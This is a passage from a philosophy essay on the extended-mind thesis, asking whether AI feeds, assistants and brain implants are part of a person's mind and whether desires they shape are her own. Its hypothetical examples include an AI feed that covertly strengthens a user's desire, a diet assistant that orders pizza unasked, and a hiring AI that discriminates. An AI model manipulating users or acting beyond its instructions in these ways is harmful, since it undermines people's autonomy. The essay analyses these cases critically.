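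Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to reply that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. But suppose Elsa reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts. Her question seems sensible, and the right answer seems to be yes. If the demon is part of her mind, though, the answer is no. Ana's question about her feed would get the same falsely reassuring answer.

Gertler's own solution is to draw the mind's boundary tightly. She argues that, strictly speaking, the mind includes only the thoughts and feelings a person is having at the moment, and that stored beliefs and desires count only because they can affect what she thinks and feels. This excludes both the notebook and the demon, but it doesn't separate Elsa's own thoughts from the ones the demon gives her, because she thinks all of them. Similarly, Ana's longing is wholly in her mind whenever she feels it, however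 much the feed has strengthened it. The unwilling addict's craving shows that a desire can be inside a person, wherever the boundary is drawn, and still not be her own.

### When a company runs part of the mind

A company also runs and updates Ana's assistant, and can change what it does. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine an intruder who changes an address in Otto's notebook while Otto sleeps. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the intruder has altered one of his beliefs without touching him. They quote Karina Vold and José Hernández-Orallo's view that, on a strict reading of the theory, a company that modifies such a tool is doing something comparable to modifying a brain.

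A rule against all such changes would be a mistake. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that shows its user facts about women's basketball. If the company fixes a fault that makes the app give wrong answers, the repair changes what the user believes. She would hardly object, since she uses the app to get the facts right.

What would count as a repair is less clear in Ana's case. Suppose the company reduces her feed's exaggeration from 1.2 to 1 overnight. If her resting level hasn't moved, her want gradually falls back from 2.5 to 1. The company has stopped influencing her if the feed is separate from her, but if the feed is part of her, the company has altered her mind by removing most of a desire she cared about. It should then have asked her first, and since she loves the coast, she would probably have refused. On the theory that the feed is part of her, Ana therefore has a reason to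 protect the exaggeration.

Clowes and colleagues also imagine a person who goes on a diet. Her assistant has learned from her past behaviour, so it keeps offering her takeaways, shows her pictures of a chicken dish she has given up, and even has a pizza delivered. If the assistant is a separate thing, it is interfering with her decision. If it is part of her, her own desires conflict, and the part of her that wants pizza can order it. Either way, she would still have to decide which desire to side with.

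Treating an AI system as part of its user's mind can also shift responsibility from the company to the user. Clowes and colleagues describe Janet, a recruitment consultant who depends on an AI system that turns out to discriminate against some candidates. If the system is only a tool that influenced her, its developer looks responsible. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions came from her own thinking, and she seems to be to blame. A company could use the same reasoning to tell Ana that the system that persuaded her to resign was part of her own mind.

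### Parts of a mind and parts of an agent

Clark and Chalmers describe Otto himself as an extended system made up of a body and a notebook. But someone could accept that Otto's belief is partly in his notebook and still deny that the notebook is part of the agent who acts.

The case against them is that a person acts autonomously only if she is aware of her reasons, reflects on them and experiences herself as the source of her actions. Of Otto and his notebook, only Otto can do this. Chalmers himself has argued that consciousness does not extend beyond the body, because outside information has to pass through the eyes and visual system before a person can use it to control her actions. A thought experiment supports the same conclusion. Suppose Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by reading his notebook. A court might need the notebook as evidence, but it would punish Otto, because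 only he was aware of doing anything.

Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza disagree. They argue that once a person has knowingly made a device part of how she thinks, it becomes part of the agent, so it is no longer an outside threat to her autonomy. They also think the law should protect such a device as it protects the body. Their argument depends heavily on the word "knowingly". When Ana installed the app, she knew it would show her houses but not that it would return her desire 20% stronger each time.

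The argument against extended agents seems right that Ana sends the resignation letter, not the assistant or some combination of the two. But this doesn't show that the desire behind the letter is her own. People in the blind-choice experiments felt they had made choices that the researchers had left to chance, and Mele's brainwashed philosopher Beth would feel that every page she wrote was her own.

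Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that whether an outside tool is part of someone's thinking is a separate question from whether it is part of the agent. The second depends on whether the person is in control or is being manipulated by someone else. They also distinguish an extended agent, a person whose abilities include those of a tool with no autonomy of its own, from a collective agent, in which two parties act together.

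Telakivi and colleagues' example of a tool is a smartwatch worn by Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD. When he becomes anxious, he sometimes bullies his teammates, although he tries hard not to. The watch detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes and reminds him of ways to calm down. His behaviour improves so much that his teammates say he is like a different person. They ask whether Ilari now deserves less credit for behaving well, because it takes less effort, or as much as before, because his intentions haven't changed. In a second example, Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot make free choices in some situations. A wearable device improves her impulse control enough for her to count as a responsible agent in situations where she previously did not.

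Both devices help people do what they already meant to do. Without his watch, Ilari will still want to leave his teammates alone but will find it harder, whereas Ana may stop wanting to live by the sea without her feed. A machine that extends a person's will therefore differs from one that helps to produce it, but this distinction doesn't settle every case, because a device that calms someone down can also change what they want.

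Ana's assistant doesn't fit either of Telakivi and colleagues' categories well. It brings up topics and writes letters, so it does more than a tool in an extended agent, but it isn't clearly a second party with aims of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category for such cases. They call thinking "midtended" when a generative system contributes content in the middle of a person's own creative process. The result is not wholly intended by the person, but the system does more than extend their thinking as a tool would. They think this is closer to thinking with another person than to using a notebook, though not the same.

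The proposal describes the resignation letter well. Ana wrote "I've been thinking about leaving", the assistant continued with "after much reflection, I am ready for a new chapter", and she changed "chapter" to "start". Assigning each phrase to one of them would be artificial. But a friend can also finish someone's sentence in a way that the person accepts and later regrets, so calling the letter midtended doesn't settle whether it expresses what Ana wanted.

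### Devices inside the skull

Implants reverse Otto's case, because they put a machine inside the body. By the parity principle, the machine's location shouldn't matter much. If a notebook outside the skull can be part of a mind, a device isn't part of a mind just because a surgeon has placed it inside.

People with implants differ about whether the device is part of them. Gilbert and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six people with epilepsy who had taken part in the first human trial of an implant that recorded brain activity and warned its user when a seizure was likely. The device didn't stimulate the brain, so it left the user to decide what to do. The long, semi-structured interviews covered set themes but let people describe the experience in their own words. Some felt more in control and more themselves with the device. Others reported severe distress,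 a loss of control and a break in their sense of who they were.

The six interviews show that the same kind of device, in the same part of the body, can feel like part of the self to one person and like an intruder to another. They cannot show how common either reaction is, and people are often wrong about what has caused a change in them. One woman in the trial came to regard her device as part of herself, but had to have it removed against her wishes when the company that made it ran out of money. If she was right, she lost part of herself as well as a useful warning system.

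An implant can also connect a person to a chatbot. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on Brad Smith, who has ALS (a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles) and cannot speak. He uses a Neuralink brain implant to control a computer. Because typing is slow, he also uses a program in which the chatbot Grok suggests replies. He picks one, and the computer says it in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted gift ideas for his girlfriend, who loved horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

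The implant detected only which reply Smith wanted to select, and he may not have wanted to joke about carrots until he saw the suggestion. He chose the joke and liked it, so it seems fair to call the reply his. But he chose from a short menu, under time pressure, and a friend who heard his voice could easily overestimate how much of the idea was his own. Without the menu, the conversation might have moved on before he could say anything.

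### Stimulators that respond unasked

Smith could at least see the options, whereas a closed-loop stimulator can act before the person has noticed anything. Suppose a woman has one for depression, and it increases the current whenever it detects signs of low mood. It does this at her father's funeral, and she finds that she cannot feel sad. The device has done what its designers intended, but if it can't distinguish grief from depression, it will treat both. She may be appalled that she feels calm, or the stimulation may have left her too calm to mind.

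Goering and colleagues (2017), in *Staying in the Loop*, worry that closed-loop devices for psychiatric illness could leave the patient out of the loop. They suggest thinking about such a device as we think about relationships. People depend on family, friends and therapists to become who they are and to act as they want, and a good relationship supports a person's agency while a bad one undermines it. A device could do either. With this comparison, the woman doesn't have to decide whether the stimulator is part of her. She can ask the same questions about it that she would ask about a friend who tried to cheer her up at the funeral, such as whether he knew what had happened and whether he would stop if she asked.

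The comparison has limits, because a friend can understand why she is sad and explain himself afterwards. The stimulator responds to an electrical pattern and can do neither. A different design could make it more like a friend in some ways. For example, a switch that paused the device for an afternoon would let her say no to it, as she would expect to be able to with a friend.

Closed-loop devices that act on cravings come closer still to reading a desire. In a pilot study, Shivacharan and colleagues (2022) implanted devices in the nucleus accumbens of two people with binge-eating disorder and severe obesity. Low-frequency activity in this region increased during the cravings before a binge, and the device stimulated when it detected that activity. Over six months, both patients gained control over their eating and lost weight. With two patients and no comparison group, the study can't show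 how much of the improvement came from the stimulation rather than from attention, expectation or hard work.

Unlike Ana's feed, such a device weakens the want it detects, so its exaggeration in the illustrative model is below 1. The patients had joined a trial to be rid of that want, so the device resembles Heath and Anderson's supports, except that it is inside the skull. But a patient who wants to stop bingeing may still want to enjoy her own birthday cake. If both wants produce the same electrical signal, the device will weaken both, and only she can say which one she asked it to weaken.

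### The off switch

An implant's effects on a person are easier to identify because someone can turn it off. Mr. B.'s taste for Johnny Cash came and went with the current more than once, so he probably did not just happen to tire of the music each time.

The same test is less informative for Ana. The effects of a feed can last for months after she leaves it, and she would know that she had left. If the effects of a stimulator fade quickly, its on and off periods are easier to compare. With the patient's consent, doctors can also switch it on or off without telling him when, so that his expectations can't explain the difference. For a closed-loop device, researchers could also record the current it delivered on one day and replay it on another, regardless of what his brain was doing. If the patient's desire was just as strong on both days, the current would be enough to explain it. If it was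 stronger when the device was responding to him, the loop would have contributed.

Even so, the off state isn't a neutral baseline. When Mr. B.'s stimulators run down, his illness may return along with his taste for the Beatles. Comparing him with and without stimulation shows what the stimulation changes, but it doesn't establish that the unstimulated man is the real one.

Two patients could also have the same record, with a desire that appears whenever the current is on and vanishes whenever it is off. One might say the treatment had finally let him be himself, and the other that he felt like somebody else's experiment. Switching the current on and off would show that the desire depends on it in both patients, but only the first would regard the desire as his own.

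Asking each patient with the stimulators on and again with them off would help a little. Mr. B. approved of his new self under stimulation, and his approval would carry more weight if he also wanted the stimulators back on when they were off. But he might want them only for relief from OCD, and put up with the Johnny Cash records as a side effect. He would then endorse the treatment in both states, but his taste for Johnny Cash only under stimulation.
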